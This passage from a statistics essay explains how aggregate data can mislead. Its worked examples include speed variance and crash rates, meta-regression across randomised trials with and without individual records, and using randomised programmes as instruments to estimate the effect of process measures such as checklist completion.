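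r(v) ≈ r(m) + r′(m)(v − m) + r″(m)(v − m)²/2

Here r′(m) is the steepness of the risk curve at the mean speed, and r″(m) is its curvature, the rate at which the steepness changes. The road's crash rate is the average of r(v) over its drivers. The deviations v − m average zero, so the middle term disappears, and their squares average s². This leaves:

crash rate ≈ r(m) + r″(m)s²/2

The steepness has dropped out, so the effect of s doesn't depend on whether risk is rising or falling at the mean speed. Roads with more variable speeds have more crashes if the curve bends upward and fewer if it bends downward. The variance has no effect on the crash rate only when the relationship is a straight line.

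In an invented case, let r(v) = exp(0.05(v − 80)), with speeds in km/h. A driver's risk is 1 at 80 km/h and rises by about 5% with each extra km/h. If speeds are normally distributed, the exact crash rate is exp(0.05(m − 80) + 0.05²s²/2). On two roads with a mean of 80, the rate is 1.03 where the standard deviation is 5 and 1.32 where it is 15. The second road has a crash rate 28% higher, although no driver's risk depends on the variance. (The approximate formula gives 24%, because it leaves out terms that matter when speeds are widely spread.)

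Reversing the sign of the exponent, so that faster drivers are safer, gives exactly the same two crash rates. Averaging the rising and falling curves to make a U-shaped curve also gives exactly those rates.

| Risk curve (invented) | Driver at 70 km/h | Driver at 80 km/h | Driver at 90 km/h | Crash rate, s = 5 | Crash rate, s = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.61 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
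| Falling | 1.65 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| U-shaped | 1.13 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.32 |

An analyst with the speed variances and crash rates of a thousand such roads, all with a mean speed of 80 km/h, still couldn't tell which curve the drivers faced. Yet the right policy depends on which curve is correct. Suppose that half the drivers on a road travel at 70 km/h and half at 90, and that the rising curve is correct. Speeding the slow drivers up to 90 would eliminate the variance and raise the crash rate by 46%. Slowing the fast drivers down to 70 would also eliminate the variance, but would lower the crash rate by 46%. If the falling curve were correct, the effects on the crash rate would be reversed.

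The claim still appeared after Davis's reply. In the University at Buffalo's *Speed Kills, But on Interstates, Speed Variance Is More Deadly* (2006), a researcher says that faster vehicles have a higher fatality rate in individual crashes, whereas speed variance raises fatality rates overall. Both statements could be true if each driver's risk of death simply rose with speed at an increasing rate.

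### Why average speed seemed not to matter

Curvature can explain why Lave found a link with speed dispersion, but not why he found none with average speed. In the invented case with the rising curve, raising the mean speed from 80 to 85 km/h increases the crash rate by 28%, as much as raising the standard deviation from 5 to 15 km/h does.

Part of the answer may be that people drive faster on better roads. Nicholas Garber and Ravi Gadiraju studied several classes of road in Virginia in 1988. When they combined the classes, crash rates fell as average speed rose, but the correlation disappeared within each class. Fast interstates are safer than slow country roads because of their design, so the combined correlation reflects confounding by group. Lave analysed each type of road separately, but according to the National Academies, neither he nor the researchers who replied to him examined differences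 in design or traffic within a type.

Davis (2006), in *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk*, shows another way an effect of speed can be missed. He simulated children running into 25 residential streets, using vehicle speeds and traffic volumes his team had measured there. Simple physics determined whether a car hit the child, given factors such as the car's distance and speed and how quickly the driver reacted and braked. On each street, the collision risk rose with average speed. But in a regression across the 25 streets, the coefficient on average speed was indistinguishable from zero, at 0.0053 with a standard error of 0.015. The coefficient on traffic volume was 0.018 with a standard error of 0.003.

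The effect of speed was stronger on busier streets, roughly in proportion to their traffic. Traffic volume varied tenfold between streets, while average speed varied at most twofold, and the differences in volume obscured the effect of speed. Davis suggests that researchers could have found the effect by grouping the streets by volume and choosing streets with different speeds in each group. But they would know to do this only if they already understood how the collisions happen.

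### The risk curve for individual drivers

Researchers need data on individual vehicles to find out which curve drivers face. David Solomon's 1964 study, the best known of the early ones, covered about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on 600 miles of rural highway in 11 states. Solomon compared their speeds with the speeds of ordinary traffic on the same roads. Crash rates were lowest for vehicles travelling slightly above the average speed and rose in both directions, forming a U-shaped curve. Ezra Hauer offered a possible explanation in 1971. A driver at the median speed is involved in the fewest overtakings, because fast drivers pass many vehicles and slow drivers are passed by many.

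Shinar describes several weaknesses in Solomon's study. The speeds of the crashed vehicles came mainly from their drivers, who had reason to understate them. Solomon also excluded turning vehicles from his traffic measurements but not from his crash count. A driver who slowed to turn and was hit from behind would therefore have counted as a slow driver.

Leonard West and J. W. Dunn tested how much this mattered with data from Indiana. Their figures below are crashes per million vehicle-miles.

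| Speed compared with the average | All crashes | Without crashes involving turning vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15.5 mph below | 42.3 | 6.3 |
| Within 5.5 mph | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| More than 15.5 mph above | 8.5 | 6.9 |

Most, but not all, of the excess among slow vehicles disappeared. The rest may still include vehicles slowing for other reasons, such as an obstacle or a queue. Errors in the estimated speeds could also contribute, since two of Solomon's critics showed in 1970 that such errors can create a U shape by themselves.

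In a *case-control study*, researchers compare vehicles that crashed with vehicles that passed the same spot under similar conditions without crashing. Craig Kloeden and colleagues did this in Adelaide in 1997, in zones with a 60 km/h limit. They compared 151 cars from injury crashes with 604 others and worked out the crash speeds by reconstructing each accident. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, and at 80 km/h it was 32 times the risk at 60. Below the limit, the risk didn't change significantly with speed. The National Academies caution that the design could have hidden a danger from slow driving, because the researchers left out vehicles that were slowing down and crashes that injured nobody.

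Other case-control results point to a rising curve. The University of Minnesota's *A Case Controlled Study of Driving Speed and Crash Risk* reports two analyses by Davis of crashes in which a vehicle ran off the road, one using data from Adelaide and the other data from Minnesota. In both, risk rose with speed and there was no sign of a U shape. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, concludes that driving faster than average raises a driver's risk and that driving slower than average does not change it. It explains the older U-shaped results by the inclusion of manoeuvring vehicles, which were at risk because of the manoeuvre rather than their low speed.

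### Changes in average speed

Other researchers study what happens to crashes when the average speed on a road changes, for example after a new speed limit. Göran Nilsson proposed a *Power Model*, in which the number of crashes changes in proportion to the average speed raised to some power. In *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries* (2019), Rune Elvik prefers an exponential model like the one in the invented case. He finds that it fits data on individual drivers better, and that the Power Model understates how steeply risk rises at high speeds.

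Elvik compares the two kinds of evidence. Three Australian case-control studies, including the one from Adelaide, give a combined coefficient of 0.046 per km/h for an individual driver's speed. Studies of average traffic speed give 0.042 for injuries of all severities. Reducing speed by 5 km/h would therefore prevent about 21% of injuries according to the individual estimate and 19% according to the traffic estimate.

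The two could agree because, if risk rises exponentially with speed, slowing every driver by the same amount cuts everyone's risk by the same percentage. The road's crash rate then falls by that percentage too, however widely speeds vary. Following the same road over time also removes the fixed differences between roads that complicated Lave's comparison. But the close match depends on Elvik and his colleagues' reanalysis of the Australian data. Its coefficient of 0.046 means that risk rises by 26% for every 5 km/h, whereas Kloeden and colleagues reported that it doubled for every 5 km/h above the limit. Fitting one curve to all speeds, including those below the limit, where risk was flat, may explain some of the difference.

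The slopes need not match when drivers slow down by different amounts. Elvik gives an example based on speed cameras, which slow the fastest drivers most. He calculates a 17% reduction in deaths from the change in average speed alone, but 29% when he adds up the changes across the whole range of speeds. He gives the fall in average speed as 2.3 km/h, but the speeds in his table imply about 3.0, which would raise the 17% only to 21%. Something similar may have happened in Norway with section control, in which cameras measure a vehicle's average speed over a stretch of road. The change in average speed predicted 33% fewer deaths and serious injuries, but the evaluation found 49% fewer.

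Differences between drivers can also make the slopes differ. People who speed are more likely to drink and drive or leave off their seat belts, so some of the apparent effect of speed in a comparison of fast and slow drivers may be due to these other habits. The Adelaide researchers excluded drivers who had been drinking, but they couldn't match drivers on everything. An evaluation of a new speed limit covers mostly the same drivers before and after, but the authorities often increase enforcement and publicity at the same time. When everyone slows down, each driver also benefits from meeting slower cars. The evaluation includes this contextual effect, which a case-control study of one driver's speed leaves out.

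Elvik uses coefficients of 0.08 for deaths, 0.06 for serious injuries and 0.04 for slight ones, so studies with different mixtures of these outcomes will also produce different slopes. *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* adds that the police probably record a smaller share of collisions at low speeds, because those collisions are less severe. If so, slowing traffic would reduce recorded crashes by more than it reduced actual ones.

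### What speed differences may still do

Elvik also uses his model to examine Lave's claim. On Norwegian roads with a limit of 80 km/h, the average speed was 76.1 km/h and the standard deviation about 7. His figures imply 18% more deaths than if everyone drove at the average speed. In his example of a narrower spread around the same average, deaths fall by about 8%. He attributes this entirely to the higher risk at higher speeds. That is almost right, but the reduction occurs because risk rises more and more steeply with speed. If risk rose in a straight line, narrowing the spread would prevent no deaths.

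Speed differences could still be dangerous in themselves. Suppose that a spread of s adds cs² to every driver's risk, whatever the driver's own speed. The crash rate is then approximately r(m) + (r″(m)/2 + c)s². Road averages reveal only the sum in brackets, just as hospital averages revealed only the sum of the individual and contextual effects. An investigator could separate the two parts by comparing drivers who travel at the same speed on roads with different spreads.

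Crash evidence gives Lave's mechanism limited support. Shinar reports that only 1.3% of vehicles in US crashes were passing another vehicle, and 3.0% were merging or changing lanes. Nearly 70% of speed-related fatal crashes involved a single vehicle. Some of those drivers may have swerved to avoid another car, but investigators in Indiana found that such "phantom" vehicles probably contributed to only 3.8% of all crashes. But a 1968 study of interstates by Julie Cirillo found more crashes near interchanges, where slower vehicles join and leave the traffic. That fits Lave's explanation, although interchanges also require drivers to make more manoeuvres.

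Lave's measure of dispersion was poorly suited to detecting such a danger because it combined speeds recorded over long periods, so some of the variation was between cars that were never on the road together. Kockelman and Ma (2007), in *Freeway Speeds and Speed Variations Preceding Crashes, Within and Across Lanes*, instead examined traffic in 30-second intervals before crashes on six Californian freeways. They found no sign that speeds or their variation changed as the crash approached. But they had to estimate speeds from detectors that recorded only the number of passing vehicles and how long the sensor was covered, so they could have missed brief changes.

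SWOV concludes that greater speed differences at the same time and place are associated with a higher crash risk, but that how much higher is not yet known. Elvik had reviewed 13 studies of the question and found their methods and results too different to combine. Dispersion can still be useful for prediction. *Safety performance metrics for decision making* (2021), a study of arterials in Georgia, found that the differences between percentile speeds were more informative about crashes than any single percentile speed. A highway agency could use these differences to choose which roads to inspect, but would need to know how crash risk varies with a driver's speed before urging slow drivers to speed up.

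## Using trial averages to find out who benefits

Lave's states differed in their roads, drivers and policing as well as in their speeds, and nobody had assigned these at random. Randomised trials avoid that problem when testing whether an intervention works on average. But readers often want to know whom it helps most, and few trials are large enough to answer that on their own. Analysts therefore use meta-regression across many trials, which they can do because published reports usually give both the estimated effect and the participants' average characteristics.

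In an invented example, three companies each ran a trial that randomly assigned their workers to take a safety course or not. The reductions in accident risk are in percentage points.

| Company (invented) | Share of staff who were new | Length of course | Reduction for new staff | Reduction for experienced staff | Reduction for all staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 day | 2 | 2 | 2 |
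| B | 50% | 2.5 days | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 80% | 4 days | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The published averages give an analyst only each company's share of new staff and the reduction in risk across all its staff. The line through the three dots rises by 6 points as the share of new staff goes from 20% to 80%. Extending it to 0% and 100% implies that the course does nothing for experienced staff and cuts the risk for new staff by 10 points. A manager who believed this would stop training experienced staff, although they benefited as much as new staff at every company. The reductions differed because the companies with more new staff ran longer courses. Randomisation within each trial couldn't prevent this error, because neither the share of new staff nor the length of the course was randomly assigned to companies.

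The earlier formula for the slope across hospitals carries over, with effects in place of risks. Let M_j be the share of new staff in trial j, v_j the reduction in risk for experienced staff there, and g_W the extra reduction for new staff, which we take to be the same in every trial. The average reduction in trial j is v_j + g_W M_j, so:

across-trial slope = g_W + Cov(v, M) / Var(M)

In the example, g_W is zero, and v rises by 6 points while M rises by 0.6, so the slope is 10. v_j covers anything that makes a course more effective for everyone at a company, including contextual effects. For instance, an instructor might explain each hazard more carefully to a roomful of beginners. In a medical example from Hua, Burke and colleagues (2016), *One‐stage individual participant data meta‐analysis models*, trials with more men show a larger effect because they also used a higher dose.

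Had the analyst plotted the reductions against the length of the course, there would have been no ecological fallacy, because everyone in a trial took a course of the same length. The companies still chose that length themselves, so the comparison could be confounded in other ways. The fallacy arises with characteristics that vary between participants and that they had before the trial began. (Process measures that the intervention itself changes bring further problems.)

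### What trial averages can miss

An analyst who relies on averages can also overlook a real difference between participants. Berlin, Santanna and colleagues (2002), in *Individual patient‐ versus group‐level data meta‐regressions*, compared group-level data with patient records from five randomised trials, which included 628 kidney transplant patients. The trials tested antibodies that suppress the immune cells responsible for rejection, and the outcome was failure of the transplant within five years. In the patient records, the treatment worked significantly better for the roughly 15% of patients with elevated panel reactive antibodies, a sign that their immune systems would attack tissue from many donors. The researchers did not find this difference in the group-level data, whether they used weighted regression, logistic regression or a Bayesian model.

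Berlin and colleagues present this as a warning about ecological bias, but low power could explain it just as well. A regression with five data points can detect only a very strong trend. And if each trial had a similar share of these patients, the averages would contain almost no information about them.

For the same reason, agreement between trials does not show that everyone benefits equally. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2020) describes trials of drugs for high blood pressure in which treatment cut the rate of cardiovascular disease by about 26%, with no detectable variation between trials. Yet the patient records suggested that the benefit was smaller for patients with lower blood pressure before treatment, over a range of about 120 to 170 mmHg. Trials that recruit the same mix of patients will tend to have the same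 average effect, however much the patients differ from one another.

### Comparing participants inside each trial

To avoid this problem, the analyst can compare new and experienced workers at the same company, and combine only those comparisons. In a *two-stage* analysis, the analyst first estimates the difference in benefit within each trial. For a yes-or-no characteristic, the analyst subtracts the reduction among experienced workers from the reduction among new workers. For a characteristic such as age, the analyst fits a regression in each trial that includes the treatment, age and the product of the two. The coefficient on the product is the *interaction*, the change in the treatment's effect for each extra year of age. The analyst then averages these differences or interactions across the trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the example, the difference is 0 at each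 of the three companies, so the average is 0 regardless of how long their courses were.

A *one-stage* analysis puts every participant from every trial into a single regression, which can work better when trials are small or the outcome is rare. Here the analyst has to keep within-trial and across-trial information apart deliberately. Hua and colleagues do this by *centring*, which means subtracting the trial's average from each participant's value. Let Z_ij be 1 if worker i in trial j is new and 0 if not. The model for that worker's reduction in risk is then:

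d + g_A M_j + g_W (Z_ij − M_j)

Here d is a constant. As with the within-study slope, subtracting the average makes the estimate of g_W depend only on comparisons within trials, while the estimate of g_A depends only on comparisons between trials. In the example, the manager needs g_W, which is 0, whereas g_A is 10.

Many analysts skip the centring and write the reduction as d + gZ_ij, which forces g_A and g_W to be equal. Suppose the three trials are equally large and each trained half its workers. This model then gives a reduction of 6.2 points for new staff and 3.8 for experienced staff, a difference of 2.4 when the true difference is zero, so an analyst can make the error even with every individual record. The 2.4 is a weighted average of the within-trial difference of 0 and the across-trial difference of 10. The across-trial difference gets a weight of 24% because 24% of the variance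 in who is new lies between companies. (This share is the inverse of Webster's magnification factor, which was 4.2 for the same three percentages.)

Comparing results pooled across all the trials for new staff with those for experienced staff has the same flaw. Company C supplies most of the new staff and had the longest course, while company A supplies most of the experienced staff and had the shortest. A company that employed only new staff would change the pooled figure for new staff without providing any comparison with experienced staff.

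Analysts also need to estimate the characteristic's own effect on the outcome separately in each trial. *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis* (Siegel, Koopmeiners and colleagues, 2025) shows why with simulated trials of antibody treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19. In one scenario, the treatment has no effect on anyone. Few patients in the early trials receive it, and those who test positive for antibodies of their own are less likely to die. In the later trials most patients receive it, and a positive test no longer makes much difference to the risk of death. If an analyst assumes that a positive test makes the same difference in every trial, it will seem to protect untreated patients more than treated ones, because the untreated patients come mostly from the early trials. The analyst will then wrongly conclude that the treatment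 works better in patients without antibodies of their own.

Mixing within-trial and across-trial information has changed the results of real analyses. Riley and colleagues had records of 28,581 patients from ten trials of blood pressure drugs, in which the share of men ranged from about 23% to 70%. When they pooled the results for men and women separately, treatment lowered systolic pressure by 9.0 mmHg in men and 10.6 in women, a difference of 1.6. When they compared men and women within each trial, the difference was only 0.8 (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.1). For age, a one-stage model without centring gave an extra reduction of 0.079 mmHg for each year of age (95% interval 0.02 to 0.14). With centring, the figure was 0.036 (−0.12 to 0.19).

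Riley and colleagues had assumed a straight-line relationship between age and benefit. When they let the relationship curve, they found strong evidence that the youngest patients benefited least. Using within-trial information for the effect of age, they predicted a reduction of 10.7 mmHg for a patient aged 55 and 8.4 mmHg for one aged 40. Including across-trial information would have lowered the prediction for the 40-year-old to 7.4 mmHg. The predicted reduction was at least 5 mmHg at every age, so the difference in benefit gave doctors no reason to withhold the drugs because of age.

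An interaction within trials also doesn't show why one group benefits more. New staff may benefit more from a course because they are new or because they are younger, and randomising the course doesn't separate the two. Whether one group benefits more can also depend on the scale. If a course halves everyone's risk, from 20% to 10% for new staff and from 8% to 4% for experienced staff, the relative benefit is the same for both groups, but the course prevents more accidents per 100 new staff than per 100 experienced staff.

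### The cost in precision

By using only within-trial comparisons, an analyst discards some of the data, and differences between participants are hard to estimate in any case. For an outcome measured on a continuous scale, in a trial with two equal arms, Riley and colleagues give the variance of the estimated interaction as:

4s² / (nV)

Here n is the number of participants, s² is the variance in the outcome that the model leaves unexplained, and V is the variance of the characteristic within the trial. The variance of the estimated overall effect is 4s²/n. If half the participants are new staff, V is 0.25, and the variance of the estimated interaction is four times as large. Detecting a difference in benefit as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect itself. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) cite this rule of thumb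 in *Methods for Integrating Trials and Non-Experimental Data to Examine Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*. If only 20% of participants are new, it takes more than six times as many. With an even split, detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect takes sixteen times as many.

Hua and colleagues measured how much precision is lost by ignoring across-trial information. They simulated 1,000 meta-analyses for each of several scenarios, some without confounding between trials. When the trials' average ages ranged from 30 to 70 but the standard deviation of age within each trial was only about 5 years, the within-trial estimate was about half as precise as the merged one, which is like discarding three-quarters of the participants. When the averages ranged only from 40 to 60 and the standard deviation within trials was about 10 years, almost no precision was lost. The loss is therefore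 greatest when trials differ greatly from one another but the participants within each trial are similar. The merged estimate also depends most on across-trial information in those conditions.

In other simulations, the treatment had an extra effect, as if from a higher dose, in every trial where more than half the patients were men. The true interaction with sex was 0.5 on the logarithmic scale used for time-to-event outcomes. The table gives the average estimates for meta-analyses of ten trials.

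| Estimate of the interaction (true value 0.5) | Share of men from 10% to 90% across trials | Share of men from 30% to 70% across trials |
|---|---|---|
| Within trials only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Merged, random effects | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Merged, common effect | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Across trials only | 1.97 | 3.40 |

When the trials were more alike, the across-trial estimate was worse, as it was for hospitals with similar completion rates, but the merged estimates were better because the across-trial information had less weight. It also had less weight in the random-effects model, which allows trials to differ for unexplained reasons. In the common-effect model with the wider range of trials, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 19% of the time.

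### When to add across-trial information

Hua and colleagues argue that greater precision never justifies the risk of bias, and that analysts should treat across-trial results as exploratory. Stewart, Altman and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, are more permissive. They advise analysts to fit models with and without separating within-trial from across-trial effects, and to report the merged result if it is similar and there is no evidence of aggregation bias. In their example, 24 trials of drugs to prevent pre-eclampsia in 30,822 pregnant women, the choice made no practical difference, and there was no evidence under any method that one type of woman benefited more than another.

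The choice did matter when Hua and colleagues reanalysed five epilepsy trials, with 1,225 patients, to see whether age affected how two drugs compared. The outcome was the time until a patient had gone 12 months without a seizure. The merged interaction was −0.011 per year of age (p = 0.004), so one of the drugs, valproate, seemed to do relatively worse in older patients. The within-trial estimate was −0.007 (p = 0.22), and the across-trial estimate was −0.013.

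Hua and colleagues seem right to conclude that there is no strong evidence of an effect of age, but their reanalysis doesn't show that the merged estimate was biased. The within-trial and across-trial estimates differ by 0.006, with a standard error of about 0.008, so chance could easily explain the difference. An analyst who followed the advice of Stewart and colleagues could therefore find no evidence of aggregation bias and report a significant effect of age. With so few trials, a test for bias will rarely detect any, so passing it is little reassurance. When the result will decide which patients get a drug, the stricter rule seems better.

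Siegel and colleagues suggest comparing two estimates of the interaction instead of testing for bias. One estimate uses a single treatment effect for all trials, and the other uses a separate treatment effect for each. If the two are similar, the analyst can keep the simpler model. If they differ by an amount that matters to patients, the analyst looks for a reason. In five trials of antibody treatments for COVID-19, the model with a single treatment effect estimated that the effect on the rate of recovery was 1.18 times as large in patients without antibodies of their own as in patients with them. With a separate treatment effect for each trial, the ratio was 1.19, and the confidence intervals were almost identical. The simpler model therefore gained hardly any precision, but Siegel and colleagues preferred it because it made the effect in each group of patients easier to estimate.

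They also recommend drawing a separate *funnel plot* for each group, which plots each trial's estimated effect against its precision. At the three companies, the most precise estimate for new staff would come from company C, which had the most new staff and the largest reduction. The most precise estimate for experienced staff would come from company A, which had the smallest reduction. The two plots would lean in opposite directions, a sign that the trials differ in something related to their mix of staff. With few trials, however, such a lean is hard to distinguish from chance.

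### How often published analyses are open to the error

Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021), in *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls*, drew random samples of medical reviews from 2002 and 2012 and found 81 that included a meta-regression of trial results. In 53 of these (65%), the analysts used an average of a patient characteristic, such as mean age or the percentage of women. The share was 69% in 2002 and 63% in 2012, which is no clear improvement. They also looked for two other problems. Of the 81 reviews, 57 had at least one of the three problems, and only two of those discussed the limitations frankly.

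These figures measure how many analyses were open to the ecological fallacy, not how many committed it. Geissbühler and colleagues counted any review that used such an average, even if its authors drew no conclusions about individual patients. The sample ends in 2012, but the problem persists among researchers who have individual records. Siegel and colleagues cite a recent review of 100 meta-analyses of individual participant data, only 15% of which reported separating within-trial from across-trial information.

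Five of the 81 reviews contained a different error. They plotted each trial's effect against the risk of the outcome in the same trial to see whether people at higher risk benefit more. Suppose a safety course has no effect at any company and accident rates differ only by chance. If the untrained workers at one company happen to have many accidents, that company will appear to have both a high risk and a large benefit. The correlation between the risk without the course and the apparent change in risk would be −0.71, even though nobody benefited.

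### Working from published subgroup results

An analyst without individual records can still use within-trial comparisons if the trials published them. Brantner and colleagues point out that reported interactions can be pooled if every trial estimated them with the same statistical model, though this is often not feasible. Trials more often report the treatment's effect in each subgroup, such as patients under and over 40. Subtracting one effect from the other in each trial and pooling the differences avoids aggregation bias, but doesn't give the size of the effect in either subgroup.

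Panaro, Röver and Friede (2025), in *Consistent Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis on subgroup specific effects and interactions*, propose a model that estimates the difference and both effects together. It needs only the published effects and their standard errors. For each trial, they calculate how much of the statistical information comes from subgroup B rather than subgroup A:

information fraction = (1/σ_B²) / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_B²)

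Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard errors of the two estimated effects. If the outcome is equally variable in both subgroups, the fraction is roughly the share of participants who belong to B. Just as Hua and colleagues centre on the trial's average, Panaro and colleagues centre on this fraction and add a separate slope for the trend across trials.

Panaro and colleagues applied the model to a small set of trials of drugs that reduce relapses in multiple sclerosis. When they pooled the subgroup results without the adjustment, less disabled patients had 0.49 times as many relapses on treatment as without it, and more disabled patients had 0.62 times as many. The ratio of these figures is 1.26, with a 95% interval that included 1 (no difference). The adjusted model gave a ratio of 1.35, with an interval that excluded 1, and so did pooling the within-trial comparisons directly. In this case,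 across-trial information had partly hidden a difference instead of creating one. They trace the discrepancy mainly to one small trial in which 48% of patients were more disabled, compared with about 19% across all the trials.

The analyst still has to assume a mix of subgroups. This assumption does not change the estimated difference between subgroups, but it does change the estimated effect in each one, so Panaro and colleagues recommend stating it. They also assume that a trial's overall effect is a weighted average of its subgroup effects, which is not exactly true of odds ratios or hazard ratios. And if a trial reports only its overall effect and the average age of its participants, it gives the model no information about whether older participants benefited more than younger ones.

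## When an intervention's effect on a process measure reveals what the process does

A worker is either new or experienced before a safety course begins, but the whole point of a checklist programme is to change how often teams complete the checklist. An analyst with several randomised trials of such programmes can plot each programme's effect on completion against its effect on complications. This plot offers better grounds for a causal claim than the others, because randomisation protects the numbers on both axes. Under certain assumptions, its slope is the average effect of a completed checklist on a patient's own risk, and the analyst can calculate it from published averages. (Using completion as a surrogate, only to predict the results of a new programme, is a separate matter with its own requirements.)

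### Random assignment as an instrument

An *instrumental variable*, or instrument, is something that changes the process, is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only by changing the process. Assignment to a checklist programme by lottery may qualify, because the result of a lottery doesn't depend on how skilled or rushed the teams are.

In an invented trial, the programme raises completion from 50% to 60% and lowers complications from 10 to 9.5 per 100 operations. Suppose that no team skips the checklist because of the programme. Then in 90 of every 100 operations, the programme made no difference to whether the team completed it. If the programme works only through completion, the risk for those 90 patients did not change, so the whole reduction of 0.5 complications occurred among the other 10. Their risk fell by 5 percentage points:

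effect of completion = effect on complications / effect on completion = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

*Bias and Bias Correction in Multisite Instrumental Variables Analysis* (Reardon, Unlu and colleagues, 2013) does the same calculation for Reading First, a US federal programme for the early school grades. The programme increased the time teachers spent on the recommended methods by 11.6 minutes a day and raised reading scores by 4.29 points. If the extra time was the only reason scores rose, each extra daily minute raised them by 0.37 points. That figure would be too high if the programme also improved how teachers used the minutes they already spent.

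With several trials, the analyst can fit a line instead of calculating one ratio. The table shows four invented trials in which completion rises by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percentage points. Each column gives the fall in complications per 100 operations under a different account of how the programmes work.

| Rise in completion (invented) | Only through completion, worth 5 points everywhere | Plus a direct effect of 1 in every trial | Plus direct effects of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | Only through completion, worth 3, 4, 5 and 6 points |
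|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 20 points | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 30 points | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 40 points | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| *Slope with an intercept* | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| *Slope through the origin* | 5 | 8.3 | 7 | 5.3 |
| *True average effect of completion* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The table has two rows of slopes because the analyst can either force the line through the origin, where both effects are zero, or fit an intercept, which lets the line cross the vertical axis anywhere. If a programme affects complications only through completion, a programme that leaves completion unchanged can't change complications either, so the line should pass through the origin. The choice makes no difference in the first column, where all the assumptions hold.

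### The nine assumptions

In *Under What Assumptions Do Site-by-Treatment Instruments Identify Average Causal Effects?* (2013), Sean Reardon and Stephen Raudenbush set out nine assumptions an analyst has to make. They consider a treatment that researchers randomise separately at several sites and that may work through several process measures, which they call mediators. The sites can be cities in one study or separate studies. The list below states each assumption in plain words, with an invented example of how it could fail.

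| Assumption | How it could fail for a checklist programme |
|---|---|
| One participant's process and outcome do not depend on what happens to other participants | Nurses from trained teams use the checklist when they help out on untrained ones |
| The programme affects the outcome only through the process measures in the analysis | The programme also pays for extra nurses |
| Each additional dose of the programme changes the process by the same amount | A second day of training raises completion less than the first |
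| Each additional unit of a process changes the outcome by the same amount, whatever the other processes are | The checklist helps only if the surgeon also holds a briefing |
| No process measure affects another | Completing the checklist leads teams to hold more briefings |
| Chance decides who gets the programme at each site | Managers move their keenest teams into the programme |
| Within a site, people whose process changes more do not benefit more, or less, from a given change | Teams respond to the programme mainly in operations where they expect the checklist to help |
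| The sites differ enough to separate the processes | Every programme raises completion and briefings in the same proportion |
| How far a site changes the processes is unrelated to how strongly they work there | Well-staffed hospitals raise completion most and also respond best to the problems it reveals |

A careful trial can guarantee random assignment, and an analyst can check from the data whether the sites differ enough. There must be at least as many sites as process measures. The assumption about doses holds automatically when each team either gets the programme or doesn't.

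For a yes-or-no process, Reardon and Raudenbush allow the analyst to replace the assumption about who benefits within a site with the assumption that nobody does the opposite of what the programme intends. The ratio in each trial is then the average effect among patients whose teams complete the checklist because of the programme, excluding those whose teams would have completed or skipped it anyway. If some teams react against the programme, the ratio can be badly misleading. Suppose that in 100 operations, the programme leads 15 teams to complete the checklist and 5 to skip it out of irritation. If completion lowers the risk of a complication by 4 percentage points for the first group of patients and 8 for the second, the programme prevents 0.6 complications and causes 0.4. Completion rises by 10 percentage points and complications fall by 0.2, so the ratio is 2 percentage points, which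 is lower than the effect in either group.

Contextual effects violate the assumption that participants don't affect one another. If the trials randomise whole hospitals, a programme changes checklist completion for all of a hospital's patients. The slope then includes the effect of a patient's own checklist plus the effect of the hospital's completion rate, b + c in the earlier formula. A hospital choosing a policy needs that sum, but a patient asking about her own operation needs b alone. If the trials randomise teams within a hospital, the contextual effect also reaches patients in the control group, so comparing the two groups misses some of that effect.

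### Direct effects

The second assumption in the table, the *exclusion restriction*, is easy to violate because people who design safety programmes usually include everything that might help. A checklist programme may also bring training, new equipment and more attention from senior managers. Any benefit from these that doesn't depend on the checklist is a direct effect of the programme.

An additional step on the way to the outcome is not a violation if completing the checklist causes it. For example, if completion prompts a team to give antibiotics on time, the benefit of the antibiotics is part of completion's effect. But if the trainers separately teach surgeons to give antibiotics on time, that benefit is an effect of the programme, and the analyst will wrongly credit it to completion.

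To see how much harm a direct effect does, let P_j be the programme's effect on completion in trial j, k the effect of completion on complications, and D_j the direct effect. The programme's effect on complications is then kP_j + D_j, and with an intercept:

slope across trials = k + Cov(D, P) / Var(P)

This formula has the same form as the one for hospitals, with direct effects in place of differences in background risk. If the direct effect is the same in every trial, the covariance is zero and the slope is correct. In the second column of the four-trial table, an intercept of 1 absorbs the direct effect and leaves the slope at 5, but forcing the line through the origin raises the slope to 8.3. Reardon and Raudenbush show that two-stage least squares, the usual method when the analyst has individual records, amounts to fitting a line through the origin with more weight on larger trials,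 so a constant direct effect would bias its estimate.

An intercept doesn't help if direct effects are larger in the trials that raised completion more, as one would expect if some programmes had more money and staff. In the third column, each 10-point rise in completion comes with another 0.2 points of direct benefit. The dots lie exactly on a line through the origin, as they would if the exclusion restriction held, but the slope is 7 instead of 5. More trials of the same kind would only estimate the same wrong slope more precisely. The analyst can make progress only by learning what else the programmes did, or by finding programmes that raised completion without the extra training.

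### When one process affects another

If the analyst knows about another pathway and the trials measured it, an obvious remedy is to include both processes in the regression. The regression then predicts each trial's effect on complications from its effects on completion and on briefings. This relaxes the exclusion restriction, because it allows the programmes to work through either process. But it requires that neither process affect the other.

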